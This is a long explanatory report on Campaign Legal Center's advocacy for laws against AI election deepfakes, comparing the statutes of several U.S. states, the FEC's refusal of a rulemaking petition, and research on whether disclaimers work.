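# Campaign Legal Center's work on state laws against AI election deepfakes

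## What is Campaign Legal Center, and what has it published on election deepfakes?

Campaign Legal Center (CLC) is a nonpartisan, nonprofit legal organisation in Washington, D.C., that works on U.S. campaign finance, government ethics, redistricting and voting. Since September 2023 it has also argued for laws against election deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated or altered audio, video or images that show people saying or doing things they didn't. CLC has made this case to Congress, the Federal Election Commission (FEC, the agency that enforces federal campaign finance law), California's legislature and a federal court. Most of the lawmaking has happened in the states. In August 2026, 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect, according to Axios's *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026), and courts had permanently blocked the laws of two more, California and Hawaii.

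### From campaign money to AI

Trevor Potter, a Republican and former chairman of the FEC, founded CLC in 2002 and is its president. He was general counsel to John McCain's 2000 and 2008 presidential campaigns, according to his biography on file with the Senate Rules Committee. He had also advised the drafters of the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002, the campaign finance law commonly known as McCain-Feingold. CLC began with a small staff, a grant from The Pew Charitable Trusts and the job of advancing that law's goals, according to its own history.

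In *Statement of Trevor Potter*, his written testimony to the Senate Rules Committee, Potter (2023) connected that work to AI. He cited an estimate that candidates, parties and outside groups spent more than $14.4 billion on the federal elections of 2020 and around $8.9 billion on the 2022 midterms, much of it on ads. Disclosure law helps voters decide which ads to believe by making sponsors put their names on an ad and making candidates "stand by" their messages. But a voter can know who paid for a clip and still not know that it is fake. Potter therefore proposed extending the rule so that sponsors would also have to stand by their use of AI. Who paid for an ad and whether its pictures are genuine are different facts, though, and much of CLC's later legal argument depends on courts treating them alike.

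### What the laws regulate, and why states write them

CLC's definition of a deepfake has varied. In his testimony, Potter described a false impression of a person speaking or acting. Adav Noti, CLC's executive director, also included fabricated events in *How Artificial Intelligence Influences Elections and What We Can Do About It*, an explainer for the general public. The broader definition can cover a fake video of ballots going into a shredder, even if no candidate appears in it. Some cases are hard to classify under either definition. Potter described a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend without limit as long as it stays independent of candidates) that used AI to imitate an opponent's voice reading words the opponent had actually posted on social media. Several statutes use a broader term, synthetic media, for content that someone has made or altered with AI or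 other digital tools.

States can regulate election deepfakes through disclosure mandates or pre-election prohibitions. A disclosure mandate allows people to distribute a deepfake if it carries a disclaimer, a notice on the communication itself that the content is manipulated or AI-made. A pre-election prohibition bans certain deepfakes during a set period before a vote, even if they are labelled. WashU Law's *Political Media* contrasts California's AB 2355, which requires political committees to print "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", with Minnesota's ban on unauthorised deepfakes of candidates, which applies even to labelled ones. Minnesota's ban covers only people who intend to injure the candidate or influence the election. Many states mix the two approaches. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* found that more than half of the 28 states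 with laws by January 2026 applied them only within a certain number of days before an election, and most exempted material with a disclosure statement.

States have begun regulating election deepfakes partly because federal law barely covers them. One federal statute bans "fraudulent misrepresentation" in campaigns, but its main provision binds only candidates for federal office and their employees and agents, and only when they pretend to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy (2023) told the FEC that a super PAC could make the same fake and apparently escape the ban. They also described someone using AI to show an election official telling voters that any past criminal conviction disqualifies them for life, which could keep many people from voting but damages no particular candidate. The provision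 also doesn't cover a candidate for mayor or governor who fakes an opponent's voice, because those aren't federal offices.

Even the narrow ban's application to AI is disputed. In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the FEC to state that the ban covers AI. The Republican National Committee disagreed. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*, in The Regulatory Review, the committee discussed AI images of Donald Trump hugging Dr Anthony Fauci that Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had circulated. It argued that the images were lawful so long as the DeSantis campaign did not impersonate Trump or claim to act for his campaign. The FEC rejected the petition. Commissioner Cooksey's reasons included the limited use of AI content in federal campaigns and constitutional concerns.

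Congress has not regulated these ads either. The Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI and elections in May 2024, but the committee's senior Republican, Deb Fischer, opposed two of them and said state legislatures were a more appropriate venue for such rules, Senator Amy Klobuchar's office reported in *Senate committee passes three bills to safeguard elections from AI*. In 2026, the law firm Wiley Rein told its clients in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* that federal law still did not regulate these ads.

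### CLC's publications

CLC's output on deepfakes is small, and it wrote most of it for a particular set of officials:

- On 27 September 2023 Potter testified at the Senate Rules Committee's hearing "AI and the Future of our Elections". He was one of five witnesses, according to Campaign Legal Center's *CLC's Trevor Potter Testifies at Senate Hearing on AI in Elections*, and he asked for wider FEC powers, a ban on the worst uses of AI and a disclaimer rule.
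- On 16 October 2023 CLC and Protect Democracy, another nonpartisan advocacy group, sent the FEC a joint comment in support of Public Citizen's petition.
- On 4 April 2024 CLC wrote to Gail Pellerin, who chaired the California Assembly's elections committee, and to the committee's members. The letter, *CLC Support for AB 2839 (Pellerin), Relating to Elections* (2024), backed Pellerin's own bill to ban deceptive AI content about candidates, election officials and voting equipment around elections.
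- On 13 May 2024 Potter wrote to Klobuchar and Fischer, the leaders of the Senate Rules Committee, two days before it took up the three federal bills. In this letter Campaign Legal Center (2024) endorsed all three: a ban on deceptive AI ads, a disclaimer requirement and a bill to produce guidelines for election administrators.
- Noti's explainer has no date on it. He mentions the New Hampshire robocall of January 2024 and looks ahead to the November election, so it belongs somewhere between them. A few of its sentences match the April letter almost word for word.
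- On 6 June 2025 CLC filed an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to a lawsuit, in *Kohls v. Bonta*. AB 2839 had become law by then, and Campaign Legal Center (2025) asked a federal district court in Sacramento to uphold it.

CLC has also covered the subject in an episode of its podcast, *Democracy Decoded*.

The June 2025 brief is the closest thing CLC has to a guide to state law. In it, CLC's lawyers cite statutes from 23 states besides California and describe about ten of them in some detail. However, they wrote it to persuade a judge that other states had laws like California's, and it does not cover changes after its filing date. CLC does not appear to maintain a running tracker of state deepfake laws or to have published a model bill. In November 2026, its website listed more than 13,000 items under five issue areas, none of them AI, and none of the 20 newest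 items concerned deepfakes. Readers who want current information need another source, such as Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a state-by-state table of bills with entries from 2026.

The brief also appears to be CLC's latest publication on deepfakes. Its AI-related work in 2026 has been about money. In May it filed an FEC complaint against American Mission and Think Big, two super PACs backed by AI investors. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), CLC alleged that each had directed more than 90% of its spending, over $10 million in total, to two Delaware corporations, and so concealed which companies made its ads and sent its messages to voters. CLC was bringing disclosure cases of this kind long before deepfakes became a concern.

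### The harms CLC describes

CLC is mainly concerned about deepfakes that give voters a false impression of a candidate. The local example it discusses in most detail is from Chicago's 2023 mayoral election. A few weeks before the vote, someone anonymously posted a clip in which a voice like candidate Paul Vallas's recalled a time when police could kill 17 or 18 people and "nobody would bat an eye". Thousands of people reportedly viewed the clip before it came down. Potter stressed that viewers could not tell who had paid for it or that AI had produced it.

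By June 2025, Campaign Legal Center (CLC) could draw on examples from the whole 2024 campaign. In October 2024, fake recordings of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were so common that the *Washington Post* published an interactive guide to spotting them. Russia's military intelligence service reportedly paid John Mark Dougan, who ran several fake news sites, to produce deepfakes against Harris's campaign. In one, an imitation of Barack Obama's voice suggested that Democrats had ordered the July attempt on Trump's life. CLC argues that state and local candidates often suffer more from deepfakes than presidential candidates do, because they have less money and press attention to help them tell voters that an ad is fake.

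These episodes show that deepfakes circulate and that both foreign governments and domestic campaigns have reasons to make them, but not that any deepfake changed an election result. Potter told the Senate that nobody could say for certain how such ads might affect a particular election, and he based his argument on the potential for manipulation.

Another worry is fake evidence that an election was rigged, which Noti's explainer covers most fully. AI could produce images of ballot tampering or shredding, or, after the polls close, audio of a candidate claiming to have rigged the count. Noti expects that such material could also bring more threats against election workers, who already face a great deal of harassment, and persuade a losing candidate's supporters to disrupt the counting and certification of votes. Most of this is a forecast, but in the May 2024 letter Potter listed false admissions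 of election interference among the things that had already happened, citing a CNN report on a viral fake recording of a candidate who seemed to say he had rigged an election.

Both concerns reflect CLC's broader fear that voters who cannot trust anything they see will give up on politics. Candidates would also suffer, because voters would disbelieve their genuine messages too. This is probably the hardest of CLC's claims to test, and labeling one ad can only partly address the loss of trust.

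CLC also warns about voter suppression. Fake messages could give the wrong place or date for voting, misstate who is eligible, or raise a false alarm about a fire or an attack to keep people at home on election day. Noti adds that disinformation already disproportionately affects Black and brown voters and that AI could make this worse. CLC has an actual American case of voter suppression to cite, and it has done so in nearly everything it has published since.

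### The New Hampshire robocall

Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a phone call from what sounded like President Biden, telling them to skip the primary and "save" their vote for the general election in November. Voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November, but Noti thought an average voter might reasonably have believed both that Biden had recorded the message and that they should do as he asked. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute, described the calls as the first known attempt to use AI voice cloning at significant scale to deter Americans from voting.

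Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls. Campaign Legal Center notes that he paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the fake audio, citing the magician's interview with NBC News. The audio reportedly cost $1 to produce and took less than 20 minutes, according to the Brennan Center.

Kramer was soon indicted in New Hampshire for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, proposed fining him $6 million and outlawed certain robocalls with AI-generated voices. The criminal charges were still pending when CLC filed its brief in June 2025.

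CLC is interested in the conduct that those charges did not cover. New Hampshire had a law against voter suppression, but none that stopped Kramer from creating a deepfake or distributing it to the public generally. If he had instead posted a video in which the same voice announced an invented policy, without advising voters to stay at home, a prosecutor would have had a much weaker case. The robocall is therefore a slightly odd example of the gap, since Kramer could be charged under existing law.

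New Hampshire enacted two bills that summer anyway. HB 1596 requires disclosure of deceptive AI in political advertising. HB 1432 goes beyond elections and prohibits deepfakes meant to embarrass, harass, entrap, defame or extort an identifiable person, or to cause them other financial or reputational harm.

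## How do the state laws differ?

Campaign Legal Center's June 2025 brief sorts the laws of 23 states besides California into two types. Some prohibit people from knowingly distributing deepfakes of candidates or other election content, and others require a disclaimer on the ad. The two types overlap. CLC lists Michigan, Delaware and New Mexico alongside Minnesota as states with prohibitions, but the first three allow deepfakes that carry a disclaimer. For someone making an ad, their laws work much like those of Florida, Utah and Wisconsin, which CLC lists as disclaimer states.

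The brief also compares when the laws apply, whom they bind and who can enforce them. Among laws that apply only before an election, 90 days is the most common window, according to *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, a comparison by the government relations firm MultiState. Colorado's rules start 60 days before a primary and 90 days before a general election. Idaho's cover only communications in the last 30 days before a primary or 60 days before a general election.

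Some laws bind anyone who distributes a deepfake, while others regulate only paid messages. Florida's law covers paid political ads and electioneering communications (roughly, ads that mention a candidate close to an election). Wisconsin's covers paid messages from candidates, parties and political committees. If nobody paid to distribute the Vallas clip in Chicago, a law limited to paid messages would not have applied to it.

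Idaho, South Dakota and Washington rely mainly on lawsuits. The person depicted can sue for damages or for an injunction, which is a court order to stop distributing the deepfake. A disclaimer protects the distributor. In South Dakota, the attorney general and any candidate the deepfake is likely to injure can also seek an injunction.

States also differ on what needs a label and what must be disclosed. Indiana's law covers media that gives a materially inaccurate picture of a person's speech, appearance or conduct and that a reasonable person would not recognise as altered. North Dakota requires a label on any political content that visually or audibly imitates a human and was made even partly with AI. Besides a label, Colorado requires distributors to include details in the file's metadata, including the tool used to make the deepfake and the date and time it was made.

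### Minnesota and Texas

Minnesota bans election deepfakes even if they carry a disclaimer. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* defines a deepfake as a recording, image or similar representation so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it shows someone's real speech or conduct. Its production must also have depended substantially on technical means, which excludes human impressionists. It is a crime to distribute a deepfake without the depicted person's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. The distributor must know that it is a deepfake or recklessly disregard whether it is.

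Minnesota's ban applies in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and again once absentee voting starts before a primary or general election. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Other Ways To Vote* (2026) says absentee ballots become available 46 days before most elections, so the period for the general election of 3 November 2026 began on 18 September. Voters could cast absentee ballots by mail or in person from then, four weeks before the date the page lists as the "Start of Early Voting", 16 October.

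In Minnesota, an ordinary first offence carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a repeat offence within five years carries up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. A state or local candidate convicted under the law also forfeits the nomination or office. The attorney general, county and city attorneys, the depicted person and any candidate likely to be harmed can seek an injunction, even before the deepfake comes out. The legislature added the forfeiture rule and the recklessness standard in 2024, according to MultiState, and Public Citizen's tracker lists no later Minnesota law.

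A defendant might still argue that the ban doesn't cover a clip with a prominent label, because no reasonable person who heard the label would believe the clip. The statute doesn't address that argument.

Texas acted earlier, in 2019, and its ban is much narrower. The Texas Legislature's *Election Code* makes it an offence to create a "deep fake video" and cause it to be published or distributed within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The video must appear to show a real person doing something that did not happen. The ban doesn't cover audio alone or still images. It also seems not to cover someone who only shares another person's video, because the offence requires both creating the video and getting it published.

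In Texas, the offence is a Class A misdemeanour, so prosecutors enforce it, and the section gives the depicted candidate no right to sue. The section has no exception for videos with disclaimers, but it covers only videos "created with the intent to deceive", and a clear label would be decent evidence that the creator had no such intent. MultiState is therefore probably too confident in classing Texas as a state that bans deepfakes regardless of labels.

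When CLC filed its brief, two Texas bills, HB 366 and SB 893, had each passed one chamber. Both failed that same month, according to Public Citizen. HB 366 would have required officeholders, candidates and political committees that spent more than $100 on political advertising to disclose altered media in their ads, the Texas Tribune (2025) reported. A similar disclosure bill, *HB 142*, was filed in the special session that July, and Open States (2025) records no further action on it. Another proposal would have extended Texas's 2019 ban to audio, images and written text, but the ban still had its original wording in August 2026.

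### Michigan and Washington

Michigan and Washington both allow a properly labelled deepfake, but Michigan treats an unlabelled one as a crime and Washington leaves it to the candidate to sue.

The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law* covers AI-generated images, audio and video that falsely depict a person's speech or conduct and that a reasonable viewer or listener would believe. The AI requirement excludes cruder fakes, such as the 2019 video of Nancy Pelosi that CLC mentions, which someone had slowed down to make her seem drunk. The phrase "technical means" in Minnesota's law could cover such a video.

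In Michigan, prosecutors must prove that the distributor knew the material falsely represented someone and distributed it within 90 days of an election. They must also prove that the distributor intended to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects and to change votes by deceiving voters, and that the distribution was reasonably likely to do both. A first violation carries up to 90 days in jail and a $500 fine, and a second within five years is a felony.

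The prohibition does not apply if the media carries a disclaimer stating that it was manipulated by technical means and depicts speech or conduct that did not occur. An audio clip must include a clearly spoken disclaimer at the beginning and end, in the language of the clip. A clip edited from an existing recording must also cite the original. The *Michigan Campaign Finance Act* separately requires certain political ads made wholly or substantially with AI to disclose this, whether or not they mislead anyone.

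In Michigan, the attorney general, the depicted person, an injured candidate or an organisation representing voters can seek an injunction, but only a permanent one. The statute expressly forbids them to ask for a preliminary order while the case continues. They must also prove by clear and convincing evidence that the distributor knew the material was false. Few plaintiffs seem likely to finish such a case before election day, so the threat of prosecution is probably the stronger deterrent.

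Washington's law has no criminal penalty. The Washington State Legislature's *Electioneering Communications* defines "synthetic media" as a realistic but false image or recording that someone has intentionally manipulated with digital technology, and that gives a fundamentally different impression from the unaltered original. A candidate whose appearance, speech or conduct has been altered in this way can seek an injunction and can sue the ad's sponsor for damages. The candidate doesn't have to prove that the sponsor meant to swing the election.

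The sponsor has a defence if the ad includes the statement "This (image/video/audio) has been manipulated". In audio, a speaker must read the statement at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes in longer clips. Broadcasters and websites are generally not liable unless they remove the disclaimer or create the deception.

The law's reach also depends on the definition in the Washington State Legislature's *Electioneering communication*. The ad must identify a candidate for state, local or judicial office, so the law doesn't cover deepfakes of presidential and congressional candidates. The ad must also appear within 60 days of the election and be worth at least $1,000, alone or together with the sponsor's other ads about that candidate. However, the Washington Public Disclosure Commission, the state's campaign finance regulator, now gives the threshold as $2,000. The definition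 also excludes spending by a candidate's own authorised committee, which on its face exempts deepfakes that a rival's campaign pays for.

The Washington Public Disclosure Commission (2024) said it does not investigate complaints under this law but has added reporting rules that require sponsors to name the technology's vendor and describe how they targeted their audience.

### California

California has several overlapping laws. The oldest, AB 730 of 2019, works much like Michigan's. It bans people from distributing deceptive audio or visual media of a candidate within 60 days of an election if they act with actual malice and intend to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive a voter. The ban does not apply if the media includes the statement "This ____ has been manipulated", according to the text on FindLaw. The law would have expired in January 2027, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed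 a bill in September 2026 that extends it to 2031, according to *Newsom Signs Election Protection Laws Creating Felonies for Ballot Interference* (2026).

AB 2839, which CLC supported and later defended, goes further. It prohibits anyone from knowingly distributing, with malice, an ad or other election communication that contains certain materially deceptive content. Content about a candidate is covered only if it is reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. The ban starts 120 days before an election and, for content about election officials or voting equipment, continues for 60 days afterwards. The extension addresses CLC's concern about fake evidence of rigging during the count.

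A disclaimer does not generally make such content lawful under AB 2839. The exceptions are satire or parody and candidates' altered depictions of themselves, both of which must be labeled. Candidates, political committees taking part in the election, election officials and people who received the content can ask a court to stop its distribution, according to the digest on CalMatters. None of the other four laws gives ordinary recipients that right.

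AB 2655 regulates large online platforms instead of the people who make or share a deepfake. The Governor of California (2024) said it requires platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. *Governor Newsom Signs Historic Legislation to Shield Elections from Deceptive Online Deepfakes* (Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman, 2024) adds that a platform's duty to remove such a post begins when someone complains. CLC's brief takes no position on the challenge to AB 2655 but notes that the two laws serve similar interests.

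Courts have blocked both of these 2024 laws. In September 2026 California enacted AB 502, which amends AB 2839's section of the state's election code. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version, *AB 502 (Pellerin)* (2025), described the bill as narrowing the ban. According to GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 502* (2026), the Senate amended the bill twice more before passing it as an urgency measure, which takes effect immediately.

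### One audio clip in five states

Suppose that a political committee independent of any candidate pays $5,000 to run a 30-second audio ad online. In it, a candidate for the state legislature seems to admit taking bribes. The committee made the voice with AI without the candidate's consent, knows the admission is false and wants the candidate to lose. It releases the ad on 24 September 2026, 40 days before the general election.

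In the labelled version, a speaker reads Michigan's model disclaimer at the beginning and end. The speaker starts with "This audio has been manipulated", the words that Washington and California's 2019 law require, then says that the events in the clip never happened.

| Law | Without the disclaimer | With the disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Crime; absentee voting began six days earlier | Still a crime on the statute's wording |
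| Texas | No offence | No offence |
| Michigan | Crime | Prohibition lifted |
| Washington | Candidate can sue the sponsor | Sponsor has a defence |
| California, AB 730 | Unlawful | Prohibition lifted |
| California, AB 2839 as enacted in 2024 | Unlawful, but courts blocked the law | Still unlawful unless satire or parody, but courts blocked the law |

AB 2655 would also have let the candidate complain to a large platform carrying the ad, had courts not blocked it.

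Texas's ban does not cover the ad, both because the ad is audio and because it comes out ten days too early. If the committee made it a video and released it two weeks later, the unlabelled version would probably be a crime there.

Other small changes in the facts also affect whether a law applies. An ad released 50 days before the election would come too early for Minnesota's ban but not for Washington's law. If the candidate were running for the U.S. Senate, Washington's law would not apply, but the Minnesota and Michigan laws expressly include federal elections. If a volunteer posted the clip for free, the Washington candidate might have no claim, because the post might not reach the minimum value.

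### Counting the states

Published counts of states with election deepfake laws have risen quickly. Kuckuk (2025) counted 23 in April 2025, in slides for the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves state lawmakers and their staff. Montana enacted its law in May, which fits CLC's June total of 24, including California. Maryland became the 30th state in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms* (2026), and Louisiana enacted a law that June. NCSL's August total was 31, including California and Hawaii, whose laws were blocked, according to Axios. Of the 29 states with laws in effect, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited deepfakes and the other 26 required disclosure. Maryland's ban applies year-round.

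MultiState also counts 31 states but puts Oregon among those that ban deepfakes even with a disclaimer. A change in the law probably doesn't explain the difference, since Public Citizen lists only one Oregon law, from March 2024. R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) covers the first 20 states with laws and reports only three prohibitions, in California, Minnesota and Texas. It is worth checking the statute itself before relying on Oregon's classification.

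California is hard to classify. R Street counted it as a prohibition state because of AB 2839, but it also has disclosure rules. Counts of laws "in effect" leave California out because courts blocked its 2024 laws, even though the state has just extended its 2019 law.

Public Citizen's table shows enacted bills in 33 states, including Massachusetts, whose law lasted only from November 2024 to February 2025. Without Massachusetts, the total is 32, one more than NCSL's, so the two organizations probably disagree about whether some state's law belongs in the category. Classifying broad laws takes judgement. Public Citizen includes New Hampshire's HB 1432, for example, although that law covers harmful deepfakes of any kind.

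Eight of the states in Public Citizen's table have laws that CLC's brief does not include: Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Nevada, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Illinois, where the Vallas clip circulated, had still not enacted a law according to the table's update of 21 October 2026. Its legislators had added several deepfake bills to a larger elections bill that May.

CLC's survey explains what the laws require and gives citations, but it presents its list as examples and stops at June 2025. Public Citizen's tracker follows individual bills, including failed ones, but gives only their status. The status can also mislead, since the table marks Hawaii's law as struck down but lists California's AB 2839 and AB 2655 simply as enacted.

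Ballotpedia's tracker, which started in June 2024, covers a much wider subject, including sexually explicit deepfakes and rules for technology companies. Only eight of the 64 deepfake laws that states adopted in 2025 up to 10 July concerned political communications, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025). Its total for all deepfake laws is therefore a poor measure of legislation on election deepfakes.

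## What does CLC recommend, and what does the evidence say?

CLC has made most of its recommendations to Congress. Its advice to states consists of one letter supporting a California bill and its later court arguments for the resulting law. Potter's September 2023 Senate testimony is still CLC's fullest account of what the rules should contain.

### Potter's proposals

Potter wanted to use and widen the federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, prohibit using AI for electoral fraud, and require disclaimers on other election material that AI has materially changed.

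The FEC could act without waiting for Congress by confirming, as Public Citizen had asked, that the existing ban covers fraudulent uses of AI. Under CLC's proposal, Congress would then extend the ban to anyone who falsely claims to act for a candidate, including a super PAC, and drop the requirement that a fake must damage the person it imitates. The FEC had asked Congress for both changes, and had wanted the broader coverage since 2004.

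Even the wider ban would apply only when a candidate seems to speak or act, so it would miss other fakes that worry CLC, such as a fake video of officials shredding ballots. Potter therefore proposed a separate law against using AI to deceive voters or disrupt the running of elections.

His disclaimer rule would cover everything else that matters to a voter. A basic disclaimer would state that the ad used AI. A more detailed one could also explain how the sponsor used it and what it imitated or altered.

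Potter proposed combining these measures by prohibiting the most harmful uses and labeling the rest, but he did not say how to tell the two apart. His testimony is therefore compatible with either banning or allowing a labeled version of the fake bribery confession from the comparison of five states. A lawmaker who regards the clip as fraud would ban it even with a disclaimer, as Minnesota does, while one who thinks the disclaimer removes the deception would allow it, as Michigan does.

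He listed options for enforcement without choosing among them. The FEC could impose civil penalties, though he thought its procedures needed fundamental reform. Congress could create criminal penalties for the Justice Department to enforce, or let candidates seek fast relief in federal court. He had reason to consider alternatives to the FEC, which had taken more than a decade to update its disclaimer rules for digital ads.

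Potter also warned that AI could help campaigns show each voter a different version of an ad, so nobody would know what other voters are being told. None of his proposals would restrict this practice.

### The bills CLC endorsed

By May 2024 the Senate had bills that roughly matched Potter's plan, and Campaign Legal Center (2024) endorsed three of them:

- The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 2770) would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about candidates to influence an election or raise money. Candidates could ask a court to have the content taken down and could sue for damages.
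- The AI Transparency in Elections Act (S. 3875) would require a disclaimer on political ads that AI had created or materially altered. It would also speed up FEC enforcement and allow meaningful fines.
- The Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act (S. 3897) would have the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that helps states run elections, write voluntary guidelines on AI for election officials.

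CLC's letter also cited a University of Maryland survey in which 83% of registered voters supported clear labels on AI deepfakes and 84% wanted to ban deepfakes in political ads, so most must have supported both. The survey is good evidence that such laws are popular, but it doesn't measure whether they work.

In its April 2024 letter on California's AB 2839, Campaign Legal Center praised three features of the bill: it banned deceptive content around elections, let candidates use labelled AI portrayals of themselves, and sped up the process for getting injunctions. CLC asked for no changes and described the bill as narrowly tailored, although the ban also covered elected officials and polling places and applied to robocalls, mailers and TV ads.

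Judging by the letter, CLC thinks a lot of material should be banned. Under AB 2839, a disclaimer would not have made an ordinary deceptive clip of a candidate legal. But CLC has also defended laws under which a disclaimer does make such a clip legal, so it supports California's approach without demanding that other states copy it.

Public Citizen's *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications* is simpler than Potter's plan, and states could copy its text. It prohibits deceptive deepfakes of candidates and parties in the 90 days before an election, unless the media carries a disclaimer. In a video, the disclaimer must stay on screen throughout and be at least as large as any other text. The depicted candidate can seek an injunction, and the state's election agency can fine violators up to $1,000, or up to $10,000 for repeat violations.

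The model law does not prohibit any deepfake that carries a disclaimer. It covers fake evidence of ballot tampering and false voting instructions only if they depict a candidate or party. It is stricter than AB 2839 in one respect, because it covers distributors who should have known that the material was a deceptive deepfake, as well as those who did know. The exemptions for satire, parody and news coverage would protect some of these distributors.

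### The FEC's refusal

The FEC turned down the easiest of Potter's requests on 19 September 2024. It had received more than 2,000 comments on Public Citizen's petition, including the one from CLC and Protect Democracy. *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey* argued mainly that Congress had not given the agency the power to regulate deceptive content in general.

On his narrow reading, a campaign breaks the ban by pretending that a message comes from its opponent, but usually not by making up an opponent's words in a message under its own name. In earlier cases, the FEC had treated an accurate notice of who was responsible for a message as strong evidence against misrepresentation. A candidate could therefore publish a fake confession by a rival without breaking the ban by disclosing that they paid for it. This is a serious problem for CLC's plan, because Potter's argument for AI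 disclaimers was that knowing the sponsor doesn't tell voters whether the pictures are real.

Cooksey also pointed to the bills in Congress, including S. 2770. He reasoned that the FEC couldn't already have authority over deceptive AI if lawmakers were still debating whether to grant it. He thought the agency lacked the expertise to write good rules, and that faked pictures were nothing new. In 1950, Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff circulated a composite photograph that seemed to show Senator Millard Tydings talking with the former leader of the American Communist Party, and Tydings lost his seat.

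The FEC did issue an interpretive rule, which is non-binding guidance. It confirmed that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses, as The Regulatory Review reported, but left open whether the ban covers deepfakes of a candidate's words or actions. Vice Chair Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, accepted that the agency's powers were limited but thought it could have settled such questions, including the effect of a disclaimer, before the November election.

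CLC answered the free speech objection by arguing that a rule against fraudulent election messages would serve First Amendment values. Potter had already conceded much of the objection about lack of authority in 2023, when he asked Congress to expand the law. His argument for a clarifying rule still makes sense, but the larger gap was always Congress's to fill.

### Unpaid speech and labels on everything

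Senator Fischer objected that the federal bills covered unpaid political speech as well as paid ads. CLC's letter to her and Klobuchar does not address this objection and describes S. 2770 as a bill about political ads. Cooksey, however, says it covers anyone who knowingly distributes deceptive AI media to influence an election. If he is right, Fischer's objection applies to that bill, because a voter who posted a fake for free could break the law.

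CLC could reply that an unpaid fake may do as much harm as a paid one. The Vallas clip in Chicago was an anonymous post. Potter had also criticised Google's parent company, Alphabet, because its disclosure policy for political ads apparently did not apply to unpaid YouTube videos. But CLC does not appear to have made that argument to Fischer. It would also have to explain how a rule for unpaid posts would avoid covering people who share a clip without much thought, though the bill's knowledge requirement would protect those who believed the clip was real.

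Chilson (2023), who testified alongside Potter, raised another objection in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Committee on Rules and Administration*. He described an ordinary campaign ad in which AI helps to write and translate the script, focus the camera, remove background noise and erase power lines from the sky. He argued that if lawyers cannot be sure that an ad contains no AI-generated content, they will advise their clients to label every ad. Voters would then learn nothing from the label, and it would take space from the speaker's message in short online ads.

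CLC has a reasonable but incomplete answer to this problem. Potter's rule covered only material uses of AI, and CLC's 2024 letter stressed that S. 3875 would exempt minor edits such as resizing an image or adjusting its colours. These limits address the power-line example, but a cautious lawyer may still label an ad when it is unclear whether an edit was material.

### Regulating deception instead of AI

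In a more recent criticism, *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) accept most of CLC's worries but dispute its remedy. They report that, according to Los Angeles County's registrar, someone used AI during California's June 2026 primary to manipulate footage of ballot counting in support of fraud claims. CLC had forecast something close to this in 2024. But they think legislators should punish the deception without defining the technology used. A narrow definition of AI would let people make the same fake with a different tool, and a broad one might cover ordinary photo editing.

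They would limit the law to conduct that causes concrete harm, such as false voting instructions, impersonation of candidates or officials, fabricated endorsements and hidden sponsors. Prosecutors would have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false and intended to deceive voters or keep them from voting. The rules would apply shortly before an election and would mainly bind campaigns, committees and paid consultants. They prefer disclosure to a ban where disclosure would be enough.

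Potter had partly anticipated this in 2023. He granted that actors could imitate a candidate's voice and that the media had long used Photoshop, but he thought AI justified special rules because it makes realistic fakes so easy to produce. That ease is a reason for legislators to act now, but it doesn't explain why a cloned voice should be illegal when an actor's equally convincing impression is legal.

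The disagreement over technology may matter less than it seems. Powers Gardner and Cleland themselves describe AB 2839 as more a deception ban than a technology ban, since it covered content "digitally created or modified". They mainly object to how long the ban lasted, its effect on satire and the right it gave almost any recipient to sue. In 2024, CLC praised the long ban and the fast route to court, so the dispute is largely about how much deception a law should cover and who should enforce it.

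The New Hampshire robocall case does not clearly support either side. A jury acquitted Steve Kramer on every state charge in June 2025, the month CLC filed its brief. His lawyers had argued that the laws did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary and Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot. Powers Gardner and Cleland don't treat the acquittal as a reason for AI-specific laws, and those defences had nothing to do with AI. But the acquittal does weaken the claim that existing state law was enough. Federal regulators did impose the $6 million fine, under existing rules against disguising a caller's identity.

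### Do disclaimers work?

CLC's case for disclaimers assumes that voters will notice them and discount what they see. Experiments support this only in part.

In 2024, Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University showed about 1,000 people ads from fictional candidates, some with AI disclaimers based on state laws and some without. They reported in *Artificial Intelligence Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates* that viewers rated candidates who ran labelled ads as less trustworthy and less appealing. Attack ads drove the effect. This penalty may deter campaigns from using AI, but it also gives them a reason to leave the disclaimer off. The penalty could easily be smaller for real politicians whom viewers already support.

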